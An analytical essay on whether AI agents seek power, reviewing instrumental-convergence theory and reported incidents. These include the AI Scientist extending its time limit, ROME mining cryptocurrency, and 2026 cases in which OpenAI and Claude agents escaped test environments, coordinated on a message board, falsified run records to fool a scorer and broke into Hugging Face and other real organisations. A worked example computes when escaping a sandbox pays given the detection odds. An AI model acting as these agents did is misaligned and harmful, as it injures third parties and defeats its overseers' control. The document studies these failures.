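Here E is the average over reward functions drawn from some distribution. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, and the factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state where the agent can either stay for good or move to one neighbour and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

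The central result compares two actions, a and b. Suppose the futures open to the agent after a include a copy of the futures open after b, so that swapping the labels of some states would turn the futures after b into some of the futures after a. Suppose also that the agent can reach these two sets of states only through a and b. Then, for every γ,

P(a is optimal) ≥ P(b is optimal), for most reward functions.

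"Most" here refers to all the ways of assigning any given reward function's values to different states. At least as many of these arrangements favour a as favour b, and strictly more favour a if it adds an option that is sometimes the best one. The proof pairs the arrangements. Whenever b is the better choice, swapping the rewards of the matching states makes a the better choice.

Suppose an agent has to choose one of three rooms and stay there forever, and one of the rooms is shutdown. Rewards of 5, 3 and 1 can be assigned to the rooms in six ways. Shutdown gets the 5 in two of them, and avoiding shutdown is optimal in the other four. With 99 other rooms and a hundred different rewards, shutdown would be best in only 1% of arrangements. Similarly, Turner and colleagues find that most reward functions for the video game Pac-Man make it optimal not to die immediately, although few of them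 resemble the game's real score. Internet access also gives an agent more options, since it can usually still do whatever it could do before and a great deal more.

Optimal agents don't always seek power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a small example in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the second is optimal twice as often.

### From optimal policies to trained models

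The theorem applies only to optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks are only partly observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, though they expect their main conclusions to carry over. They also point out that counting arrangements equally ignores the fact that designers try to choose a good reward function. They conjecture, but do not prove, that keeping options open leads to taking resources at other agents' expense.

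Two later papers tried to narrow the gap. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaced optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable if changing its settings, such as the reward it works towards, can redirect its choices to other outcomes. A program that always picks the first item on a menu isn't retargetable, because changing its reward doesn't change what it picks. Turner and Tadepalli show that retargetability is enough to produce the tendency to seek power, and many procedures that are far from optimal are retargetable.

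*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers the goals that training leaves open, which are all those under which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the agent was trained with a reward for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "get to the end" fit this training equally well. When testers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

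Suppose a trained agent is in an unfamiliar situation where it can shut down or carry on. Swapping the reward of the shutdown state with that of another state it never saw in training wouldn't change its behaviour in training, so the swapped goal fits that training equally well. If the agent could keep returning to any of n unfamiliar states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit its training favour avoiding shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least 90%.

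The figure is less of a prediction than it looks, because it depends on several assumptions. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, that training picks this goal at random from all the goals that fit its training, that rewards are never negative, and that the agent cares a lot about the future. They also assume that the agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it knew in training. A coding agent that finds an open network connection can usually get back to such a state, because its files and its task are still there.

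In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) objects to the counting itself. An agent acts on its own values, and how it would act if those values were rearranged tells us little about what it will do. His "Dreamland" example replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move among but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, most arrangements of the rewards favour going there. Either designers can remove the danger by offering agents a Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent will see that all those states are much the same, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour. By the same counting, most optimal agents would stay in a sandbox with enough empty rooms, but I doubt anyone would rely on that to contain them.

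*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a weaker claim. It argues that there is some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal, but shows that this idea often can't be used to rank an agent's options unless we know something about its final goals. The idea is more predictive when the agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. An agent deciding whether to get round a network block is far from having that chance, so we would need to know what it is trying to do to predict its choice.

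### Does a trained model maximise anything?

Omohundro argued that advanced systems would come to act as maximisers. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, wasting time and money without ending up anywhere better. According to a theorem in economics, an agent can avoid losses of this kind only if it acts as if it maximises the expected value of some consistent measure. Omohundro expected self-improving machines to find and remove such weaknesses in themselves.

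Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, doubt that the pressure would be so strong. Exact maximising takes too much computation. An agent might also reasonably decide not to turn itself into a maximiser, because it could lose values it had failed to write down. People aren't maximisers, but they rarely lose money repeatedly to the same trick. Many people also turn down power and money, which is a problem for a theory meant to cover intelligent agents in general.

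Armstrong and colleagues conclude that Omohundro's weaker claim, that an AI system could develop these drives, is almost certainly true. The stronger claim, that it very likely would, depends on assumptions he didn't establish. They suggest using his account the way economists use supply and demand curves, as a simplified picture that helps people see how a real case differs.

I think this objection weakens predictions about superintelligence more than predictions about sandbox escapes. A system can get round a network block without maximising anything, if it chooses some of its steps because they help finish the task and finds that one of them needs access the block prevents.

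### When the limit is part of the goal

Thorstad mainly objects that Bostrom's definition assumes too quickly that an agent will pursue whatever would be useful to it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An AI agent can also have several goals, and one of them can be to stay within its limits. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the extreme case of an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

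Omohundro would agree, since the drives he describes operate only when nothing in the system contradicts them. People disagree about how hard it is to build in something that does. Those who think it is hard point to cases where training produced a goal close to the intended one but not the same. Thorstad discusses an agent that learned to open chests with keys and also came to value collecting keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. He thinks a model trained on nearly all of human knowledge is much less likely to make this mistake. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons.

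This is decent evidence that the model can recognise an unacceptable method when somebody describes it, but weaker evidence about what an agent will do after three hours of failed attempts, when the method is a small step that nobody has described. Thorstad is also arguing against a much larger claim, that AI agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He admits that he might bend his scruples from time to time, and an agent that did the same could go past the limits of a sandbox.

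Developers can also penalise agents in training for crossing a boundary. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a model with misaligned goals would behave well only as long as it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. The rewards it earned for behaving well in training would then reinforce its misaligned goals. This argument assumes that the model already has such goals, but penalties might instead teach it to respect boundaries wherever it finds them. It is hard to tell which has happened. If supervisors caught every crossing in training, a model that had learned "don't cross" would behave the same there as one that had learned "don't get caught crossing".

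### A standing drive or a stubborn worker?

Suppose the river-forecasting agent from earlier takes forty minutes of computing time that nobody granted it. There are two quite different explanations. The agent may have a lasting drive to acquire resources, and gather computing power, money and access because they are useful for whatever it does next. Or it may only be trying to finish the repair, with the time limit as one more obstacle, like a missing file.

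You could tell persistence from a resource drive by giving the agent an easier job. If the repair takes ten minutes, a persistent agent has no reason to touch the limit, but an agent with a resource drive still has a reason to take more time if it can do so easily. You could also look at what the agent acquires. A persistent agent goes after things that might help with the repair, such as last year's rainfall figures, while an agent with a resource drive goes after passwords, money and spare computers that have nothing to do with rivers. Once the program works, the persistent agent stops, but the other keeps its access and may try to make it last, for example by copying itself to another machine. An impossible repair should make persistence much more troublesome, because every permitted method fails, but there is no special reason for it to strengthen a resource drive.

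Omohundro's chess robot has a standing drive to acquire resources, while his remark about barriers describes persistence when a task is blocked. An agent that breaks through a block, takes one file and goes back to work is evidence of persistence, but poor evidence of a standing drive. Letting an agent report that a task can't be done, and giving it some credit for saying so, should reduce this kind of persistence. It would do little about a resource drive, which doesn't depend on the agent being stuck.

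The distinction between seeking resources for a task and seeking them for their own sake fades as tasks get longer. An agent told to keep a city's river forecasts accurate for ten years isn't finished until the ten years are up, and almost any resource might help. Even a short task can go on indefinitely if the agent keeps checking its work, as Bostrom's paperclip maker does. Training could also lead an agent that often needed extra resources to collect them for their own sake, as the agent with the keys did.

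### A worked example

A small calculation illustrates how an agent can go past a limit without any drive to acquire resources. The numbers are invented and don't model any real system. The agent gets a reward of 1 if it succeeds at its task and 0 if it fails. Its chance of success is 0.2 if it stays inside the sandbox and 0.9 if it goes outside. If it goes outside, it is detected with probability q, and detection cancels the reward and adds a penalty L.

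Staying inside is worth 0.2 on average. Going outside is worth 0.9 if nobody notices and −L if somebody does, so it pays when

0.9(1 − q) − qL > 0.2, which is the same as q < 0.7 / (0.9 + L).

If the penalty is as large as the reward (L = 1), the agent does better outside unless the chance of detection is above about 0.37.

If the task is impossible from inside, as some tasks in a 2026 evaluation were, the 0.2 becomes 0 and the condition becomes q < 0.9 / (0.9 + L). With L = 1, the threshold rises to about 0.47. If the real chance of detection is 0.4, going outside is worth 0.14, which is less than the 0.2 available inside when the task is merely hard, but more than the 0 available when it is impossible. The same penalty and chance of detection therefore deter the agent from the hard task's shortcut but not the impossible one's, although its goal hasn't changed.

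| Penalty L | Threshold for q, hard task (0.2 inside) | Threshold for q, impossible task (0 inside) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

If the only penalty for going outside its limits is losing the reward, an agent facing an impossible task can expect to gain by doing so unless detection is certain, because it would earn nothing by staying within them. Large penalties make up for weak monitoring, but only if the agent expects them. At L = 1, a reward of 0.2 for honestly reporting that the task is impossible brings the detection threshold back down to 0.37.

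If the limit is part of the goal, the agent also loses some amount c whenever it crosses the limit, whether or not anyone notices. With c above 0.7, it stays inside on the hard task even when nobody is watching. On the impossible task, c must be above 0.9, so an aversion strong enough to keep the agent inside on hard tasks can still be too weak on impossible ones. If the task is easy, with a 0.9 chance of success inside as well, the agent gains nothing by going outside unless it values being outside in itself, as it would if it had a resource drive.

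The same inequality applies during reinforcement learning, even if the model never calculates it. In training, q is the share of crossings that the developer catches, and the inequality compares the average rewards for crossing and for staying inside. If the developer catches 30% of crossings and L is 1, crossing earns 0.33 on average and staying inside earns 0.2, so training would tend to favour crossing.

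## Have programs taken more time, memory or computing power than they were given?

A program can take more than its share of a computer without calculating whether doing so would benefit it. The ecologist Tom Ray demonstrated this in the early 1990s with Tierra, a system in which small programs copied themselves into a shared block of memory. Tierra gave each program a share of processor time and, when the memory was full, deleted programs, mostly the oldest. The copies contained occasional errors, and errors that made a program copy itself faster tended to spread.

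Ray ran Tierra on a virtual computer, software that imitates a machine with its own instruction set, partly for safety. Self-copying programs that evolved directly on real hardware might have become computer viruses, which would have been hard to remove because they kept changing. A Tierran program can't run outside the virtual computer, so the real machine treats it only as data.

Inside Tierra's virtual computer, programs soon appeared that had lost their own copying code and ran a neighbour's instead. These parasites were shorter, so they copied faster. Other programs then captured the parasites' processor time and used it to copy themselves, which gave them more processor time than Tierra had allotted them. No rule forbade this, and nobody had designed the programs to do it.

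### Avida and the limit on copying

Avida, a later system of the same kind, did have a rule in one experiment. Programs in Avida run faster if they perform certain tasks, so they also copy themselves sooner. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' own stories about evolving programs, describes how Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, tried to hold the copying rate steady because increases would have confused his study of how programs withstand harmful mutations. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

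Copying rates stayed level at first and then began to rise again. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms now stopped copying when they received those inputs, so they passed the test but still copied quickly everywhere else.

Ofria then made the test's inputs random, like those in the normal environment. This helped, but copying rates kept rising because organisms now performed the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time. In a simplified model, an organism that performs a task with probability p has a 1 − p chance of passing the test and then a p chance of gaining speed in the normal environment. The chance of both is p(1 − p), which is zero for an organism that always performs the task and highest when p is one half. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the normal environment and deleting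 any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

The test deleted every fast copier it could detect, so the ones it missed survived and their descendants filled the population. These organisms had no way of representing the limit, so it would be misleading to say they deceived Ofria.

A limit can also fail because it measures the wrong thing. Lehman and colleagues describe GenProg, which repairs faulty software by evolving variants of it. In one project, researchers capped the processor time a variant could use, and GenProg produced variants that slept forever, which kept them within the cap because a sleeping program does no computing. In a 1997 class tournament at the University of Texas at Austin, one evolved player of noughts and crosses won many games by opening with a move extremely far away on an unlimited board. Its opponents ran out of memory and crashed when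 they enlarged their records of the board to include the move, but the winning player did not exceed any limit itself.

### The AI Scientist's time limit

Unlike Tierra's programs, language models can read a time limit and rewrite the code that sets it. In 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI presented the AI Scientist, a system in which language models propose a machine-learning experiment, write and run the code, and write a paper about the results. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports three cases in which the system used more resources than its developers wanted. The developers acknowledge running it with minimal sandboxing.

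In one run, the system wrote experiment code that relaunched the system itself, and the number of running processes grew out of control until a person intervened. In another, it edited the code to save a copy of the model being trained after every update, and the copies filled nearly a terabyte of storage. Both runs wasted resources more than they breached a limit. The developers mention no cap that either run exceeded, and they recommended limiting storage afterwards.

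Each experiment had a time limit. When experiments exceeded it, the system "in some cases" tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. A later paper on the same project, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), lists a two-hour limit per experiment and up to four retries after an error, for the version of the system that starts from human-written code templates. The settings in 2024 may have been different.

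The system had evidently encountered the time limit, since it tried to change it, but the developers don't mention telling it to leave the limit alone. They also don't say how many times it tried. Their experiments produced hundreds of papers, mostly on a single server over about a week, so "some cases" could be a small or large fraction of the runs.

Another detail in *The AI Scientist* makes the edits look less sinister. The developers had forgotten to create a results folder in one of their templates, and they were pleased that the system noticed and fixed the resulting error in every run that produced a paper from that template. A missing folder and an expired time limit can both stop an experiment from finishing, and editing the code can solve both problems. The developers wanted the system to fix the folder but not to change the time limit, because only the limit was deliberate. If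 nobody explained that the limit was deliberate, the model had to infer it.

That explanation doesn't fully excuse the behaviour. Unlike a missing folder, a time limit is usually deliberate, and the large amounts of code used to train the model contain many such limits. The developers thought that bypassing an experimenter's constraints had implications for AI safety. But a system that lengthens its deadline to finish an experiment is trying to complete its task, and nothing in the report suggests that it sought computing time for any other purpose.

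### Bills that nobody meant to run up

Overruns can also happen when no model makes any decision about a limit. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which language-model agents overran a budget, each documented in a public bug report. The cases involved 21 software frameworks for building agents. In a typical retry loop, an agent keeps retrying a failing step, at a few cents per attempt, until its owner owes thousands of dollars. Some of the frameworks had no way to set a spending cap.

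Agents that share a budget can overspend because of timing alone. If three agents with one dollar left between them check the balance at the same moment, each reads a balance of one dollar and spends it. Khan reproduced this fault in a program where several agents drew on one budget without coordination, and it overspent in all 30 runs. A version that let only one agent at a time check and spend never overspent in 30 runs. The agents had the same goals in both versions, so the bookkeeping caused the overspending.

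Khan's catalogue shows that such overruns recur across independently built software, but he warns that it can't be used to estimate how common they are, because he searched public bug reports specifically for overruns. It doesn't cover closed commercial platforms. Two people independently classified the cases, and they agreed well on which were confirmed incidents but only moderately on their causes.

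Some agents exceed their budgets because they misjudge how much work is left. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five leading models on solving box-pushing puzzles, searching for information, repairing software and managing a simulated warehouse. They recorded complete runs and replayed them to the same model one step at a time. After each step, the model had to estimate how much more of its budget it would need, or declare the task impossible.

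In all twenty combinations of model and task, the models underestimated the resources they still needed more often than they overestimated them. On runs that eventually failed, the models still judged the task feasible in more than 70% of their answers after using 60% of the budget. Stopping whenever a model declared the task impossible would have cut the number of tokens (the pieces of text that models process) used on failing runs by 28% to 64%. It would also have stopped a few runs that were going to succeed, lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

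Lin and colleagues asked for these estimates after the runs had ended, so they tested the agents' judgement, not their willingness to break a rule. The results still offer a simple explanation for many overruns, since an agent that always expects to finish in two more steps will keep going.

Telling an agent its budget doesn't always keep the agent within it. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) describes agents that were told their remaining budget after every turn, advised on how to save it, and rewarded in training for staying within it. They still didn't always comply, and the paper concludes that a strict budget also needs a cutoff. The experiments used two sizes of one model family in simulated environments, but they weaken the case for concluding that an agent chose to defy a limit just because it knew the limit and exceeded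 it, since an agent can know its budget and still plan badly.

### ROME and the cryptocurrency

The most serious report of misused computing power is *Let It Flow* (2025), by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. The team used reinforcement learning to train ROME, an agent for software work. Alibaba's cloud firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic resembled cryptocurrency mining, which uses large amounts of computation to earn digital money.

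The team first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as an intruder or a badly configured network. The violations recurred at irregular intervals in several training runs. The team compared the firewall's records with the training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent used tools and ran code. The logs showed the agent starting the relevant steps.

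According to *Let It Flow*, the agent ROME diverted graphics processors from training to cryptocurrency mining, which raised the team's costs and exposed it to legal and reputational trouble. Mining was neither requested in any task nor needed to complete one. The agent also once set up a connection to a computer outside Alibaba's cloud, so ROME is a case of unrequested escape as well.

The limit here concerned what the processors were for more than how much of them the agent could use. The team had set them aside for training, and the agent used them for mining. The account doesn't mention whether the agent had been told what the processors were for, how many episodes involved mining, how long the mining lasted or how much money it earned. The only indication of frequency is the word "intermittently". The firewall flagged the activity first, and the team connected it to the agent only afterwards.

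Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) brought the case to a wider audience in March. It reported that the researchers had tightened the restrictions on the model and improved its training, and that neither they nor Alibaba had immediately responded to requests for comment. The team had also built practice tasks with hidden security traps and trained the model on examples of completing them safely. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected the incident to Omohundro and Bostrom's idea of "convergent instrumental goals".

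That reading is possible, since mining earns money. ROME's mining also had nothing to do with its assigned tasks, so it can't be explained as persistence at a task, as the AI Scientist's extension of its deadline can. But money would help ROME only if it could collect and spend it, and *Let It Flow* doesn't describe it doing either. The paper calls the behaviours "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning. The phrase is awkward because side effects don't usually serve a goal, as "instrumental" implies these did.

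The agent may have started mining without any plan for the proceeds. During training, a model tries many actions, and an irrelevant one can become more common if it occurs in runs that succeed for other reasons. Mining software also appears often in the text that models learn from, so an agent with a command line and powerful processors might simply reproduce a common pattern. Or it could have installed software that contained a hidden miner. The timestamps would still match in that case, because the agent's own command would have started the traffic.

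### One phenomenon or several?

Many people who collect these stories treat them as instances of one tendency. In *AI Finds A Way*, a sequel to the collection by Lehman and colleagues, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) gathered 26 more anecdotes. They argue that surprising creativity is a general feature of complex learning systems, not just of evolving programs. They also think that powerful language models can make the old failures worse. *The AI Scientist* cites the Lehman collection when it discusses the edited time limit.

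Avida and GenProg resemble the training behind reward hacking in one way, which is that they kept whatever scored well. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) similarly says that a reinforcement learner that gets an impossibly high score by hacking its environment doesn't "know" that it is breaking the rules. In all these cases, a designer who wants to prevent overruns should measure the resource itself, somewhere the program can't alter the measurement.

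But the cases differ in how readily the behavior would carry over to a new system. An Avida organism that evades one test has no general ability to evade tests. If Ofria had moved it to a system with a different limit, its descendants would have had to evolve a new trick over many generations. A language model that learns to treat limits as faults might treat a new limit that way the first time it ran in an unfamiliar system. An agent that valued resources in themselves would be more worrying.

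A record that a program used more than its allowance doesn't show which of these possibilities occurred. Of the explanations that fit each case, the table gives the one that assumes the least.

| Case | Limit | Had anyone told the program? | Least demanding explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | A share of processor time | No, it couldn't understand | Selection |
| Avida | No mutant may copy faster than its parent | No, it couldn't understand | Selection |
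| GenProg | A cap on processor time | No, it couldn't understand | Selection |
| AI Scientist, time limit | Running time per experiment | It encountered the limit, but no instruction to respect it appears in the account | A coding shortcut |
| Khan's catalogue | Money, often without an enforced cap | Varies | Faulty software or no cap |
| Agents trained on budgets | Tokens, tool calls or steps | Yes, after every turn | Poor planning |
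| ROME | Processors reserved for training | Unclear | An accident of training, or harmful software |

The shortcut explanation may be wrong, and the AI Scientist's model may have recognised the time limit as deliberate and overridden it anyway. Researchers could test this by giving the same system a slow experiment under two conditions. In one, the limit would be an unexplained number in the code. In the other, researchers would add a note that other people need the server and that the system must report any experiment too slow to finish. If the system stopped editing the limit in the second condition, the shortcut explanation would be enough. If it continued, it would be overriding a limit whose purpose it had been told, though perhaps only to finish the experiment.

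ROME is the only case here that gives much support to the idea that an agent acquired resources for their own sake, and better records could strengthen or remove that support. The model might have mentioned a use for the money in the text it produced before it began mining. The software it ran would show whether the miner was hidden inside something else, and the account that received the coins would show whether the agent chose where they went. It would also help to know whether mining became more common as training continued, which we would expect if the rewards were strengthening it. The team saw no clear pattern over time in the violations, which is weak evidence against a steady increase.

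## Have AI agents left their test environments without being asked?

Another model had escaped without being asked before ROME connected to an outside computer. OpenAI described the case in September 2024 in the system card, a document about a model's abilities and risks, for o1, one of the first models that reasoned at length before answering. In one cybersecurity test, a version of o1 that didn't yet have its safety measures had to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Because of a bug, the practice computer never started, so the task was impossible to do as intended. The model searched the network and found that the testers had accidentally left open the controls of the machine hosting the test. It tried to repair the practice computer, failed, and then used the controls to get the text another way.

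OpenAI described this as benign troubleshooting of the kind it expects from its models. It also noted that the model had gained extra access when its goal proved impossible, as theories of instrumental convergence predict. The model stayed on OpenAI's own machines and harmed nobody. The larger incidents of 2026 mostly began the same way, with a task that an agent couldn't complete as intended, but in those incidents the agents reached other people's computers.

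### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could exploit flaws in software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public. The other was an internal research model that it didn't plan to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to break in and retrieve a "flag", a piece of text that proves it succeeded.

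OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full capabilities, so it switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work. According to its August 2026 technical report, the agents also ran without the standing instructions and automatic reviews that OpenAI's products use. They had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal service that many agents shared.

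OpenAI had several warnings that this service was a weak point. Since May, agents in training runs had been using it to leave each other messages, and some had used it to reach the internet. On 26 June, agents in an earlier ExploitGym run gained administrator control of it. An alarm went off the next day, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the service and it went down. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the route to administrator control and restarted the tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for security incidents hadn't yet understood how much the agents were communicating.

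By 8 July agents had reached the internet again, and they then exploited previously unknown flaws in the service. On 10 July one agent found working login details exposed on the web for accounts at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The next day agents broke into the company's production systems, which serve its users. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on one server to administrator-level control over several groups of servers. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and outside investigators couldn't establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

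The agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, taken credentials for many of its internal systems, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data, parts of which they posted publicly. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, but the company had to rebuild servers and replace credentials. Its security team spent two weeks on the aftermath, according to a Czech news article's account of California's lawsuit against OpenAI (Centrum.cz, *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*). The agents also broke into a customer's application on the cloud service Modal, and used somebody's account on another, unnamed service to store what they had collected.

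Hugging Face noticed the attack first, with the help of an AI system that sorts its security alerts, but it didn't know whose agents they were. When its staff asked commercial AI models to analyse the records of the attack, the models' safety filters blocked the requests, so the company used a model that anyone can download and run without such filters. The attackers' filters had also been off. Hugging Face eventually recovered about 17,600 separate actions, according to the company's own timeline, quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

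OpenAI took longer to discover that its agents were involved. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July an alarm went off at OpenAI because agents were taking over parts of its research systems. Some of these agents ran on a different unreleased model and had found tools and keys that the earlier agents had left behind. While cleaning up, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that it had already cancelled two of those credentials during its investigation. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, ten days after its agents first broke in.

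### Who took part

OpenAI let three outside researchers study how the agents had behaved: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) contains most of what outsiders know about the agents' conduct.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help where others could find it, and the request grew into a message board. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and 5% on GPT-5.6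 Sol.

Only a small share of the agents OpenAI launched attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If that means at least 20,000, no more than 6% ever used the board and no more than 3.5% joined the attack. The rate was much higher among the 533 agents METR looked at, which had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack. Over 90% of them joined in, but they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the 90% measures how readily agents like that joined an attack, not how common participation was overall.

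The agents on the board had mostly been working on tasks for which no model had ever produced a correct answer. These were 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, or 22%, but OpenAI found that they made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Counting each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board when they were allowed to reason for longer. Hopeless tasks may therefore have made agents more likely to use the board in two ways, by ruling out the permitted methods and by keeping the agents working.

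METR reports that ExploitGym's developers think 30% to 40% of the target programs may be impossible to break into using the flaw the agent is supposed to use. But only 22% of the tasks had never been solved by any model, so unless the estimate is too high, models have sometimes produced the right flag for a task that could not be solved the intended way.

The evidence fits persistence at assigned tasks better than a standing drive to acquire resources. The agents collected passwords and administrator accounts and gained access to somebody else's cloud computer, but METR traced most of this activity back to their tasks. One of the main coordinating agents was looking for a connection between Hugging Face's servers and its own test. When other agents found none, it seemed to stop pursuing the idea, though its record ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of budget.

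The agents took risks for each other, which is harder to explain if each cared only about its own score. Some agents near the end of their budgets ran experiments that could ruin their own tasks, because the results would help others cheat. Coordinators sent recruiters to find volunteers, and the recruiters sometimes put a lot of pressure on them. One researcher suggested to METR that OpenAI's training in teamwork might have taught the agents to treat messages from other agents as instructions.

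### Answers or the marking scheme?

OpenAI says the agents carried out the attack to cheat by finding the solutions, which they expected Hugging Face to have. METR concluded instead that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program decides whether an agent has passed.

According to METR, the agents didn't need to steal answers, because within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had also read the published paper on ExploitGym, and took it to mean that the scorer would read the record of each run and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. So they needed a way to make a cheated flag look legitimate, and hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs at Hugging Face that would show them how the scorer made its decision.

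As METR understands it, OpenAI's scorer didn't include the check the agents expected, so any agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated. If METR is right about the motive, the agents spent two and a half days breaking into another company to get around an unenforced rule.

METR's explanation of the main attack is better than OpenAI's, because the agents already had the answers and so had little reason to break in for them. OpenAI's account fits the earlier hours, when agents asked on the board for public material about the tests. Keeping solutions off the internet would help against agents that want answers, but it would not have removed these agents' reason to attack. Telling agents that a strict examiner would read their work may have made things worse by giving them something new to defeat. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the run records that METR examined,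 apparently always as small trials of a way to fool the scorer.

On either account, the agents understood the rules. Their instructions said that only the intended flaw would count. METR found that agents recognised in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical, but joined in because it would help the other agents.

The outside inquiry had serious limits, most of which METR describes itself. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They looked only at events up to 13 July, so they didn't examine the takeover of OpenAI's own systems. They had also agreed not to investigate how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. They couldn't question the research model because OpenAI had locked it away. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, though METR says that, apart from the removals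 noted in the text, OpenAI took out nothing important to the conclusions. METR also admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of its wording.

There were about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words long, so the researchers had AI agents read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and couldn't rule out that it had lied. The counts of agents and messages are probably sound, because the researchers could trace messages back to the agents that wrote them, but the account of motives is less reliable. The researchers hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publishing, which may be why the two accounts were never reconciled.

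### Anthropic's search of its own records

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar. It went through 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation. Four of the six involved the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

In each one, Anthropic had told the model to find a flag by breaking into an invented target, and had said there was no internet access. The model did have access, because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had misunderstood each other. The usual cybersecurity safeguards were off.

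Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack an invented company whose name happened to match a real company's web address. It had trouble reaching the invented company, found the real one, and took credentials and a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real but carried on, in two cases after deciding that the company must be part of the exercise.

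Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on PyPI, the public library from which most people install Python software. Early in the run it had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model got into a security company's database through one of them. Unlike ROME, whose mining had no obvious purpose, it had also tried to find money for a step in its task, which was buying a phone number it needed to open an account.

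An internal research model couldn't reach its target either, so it scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company was real. Anthropic was able to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

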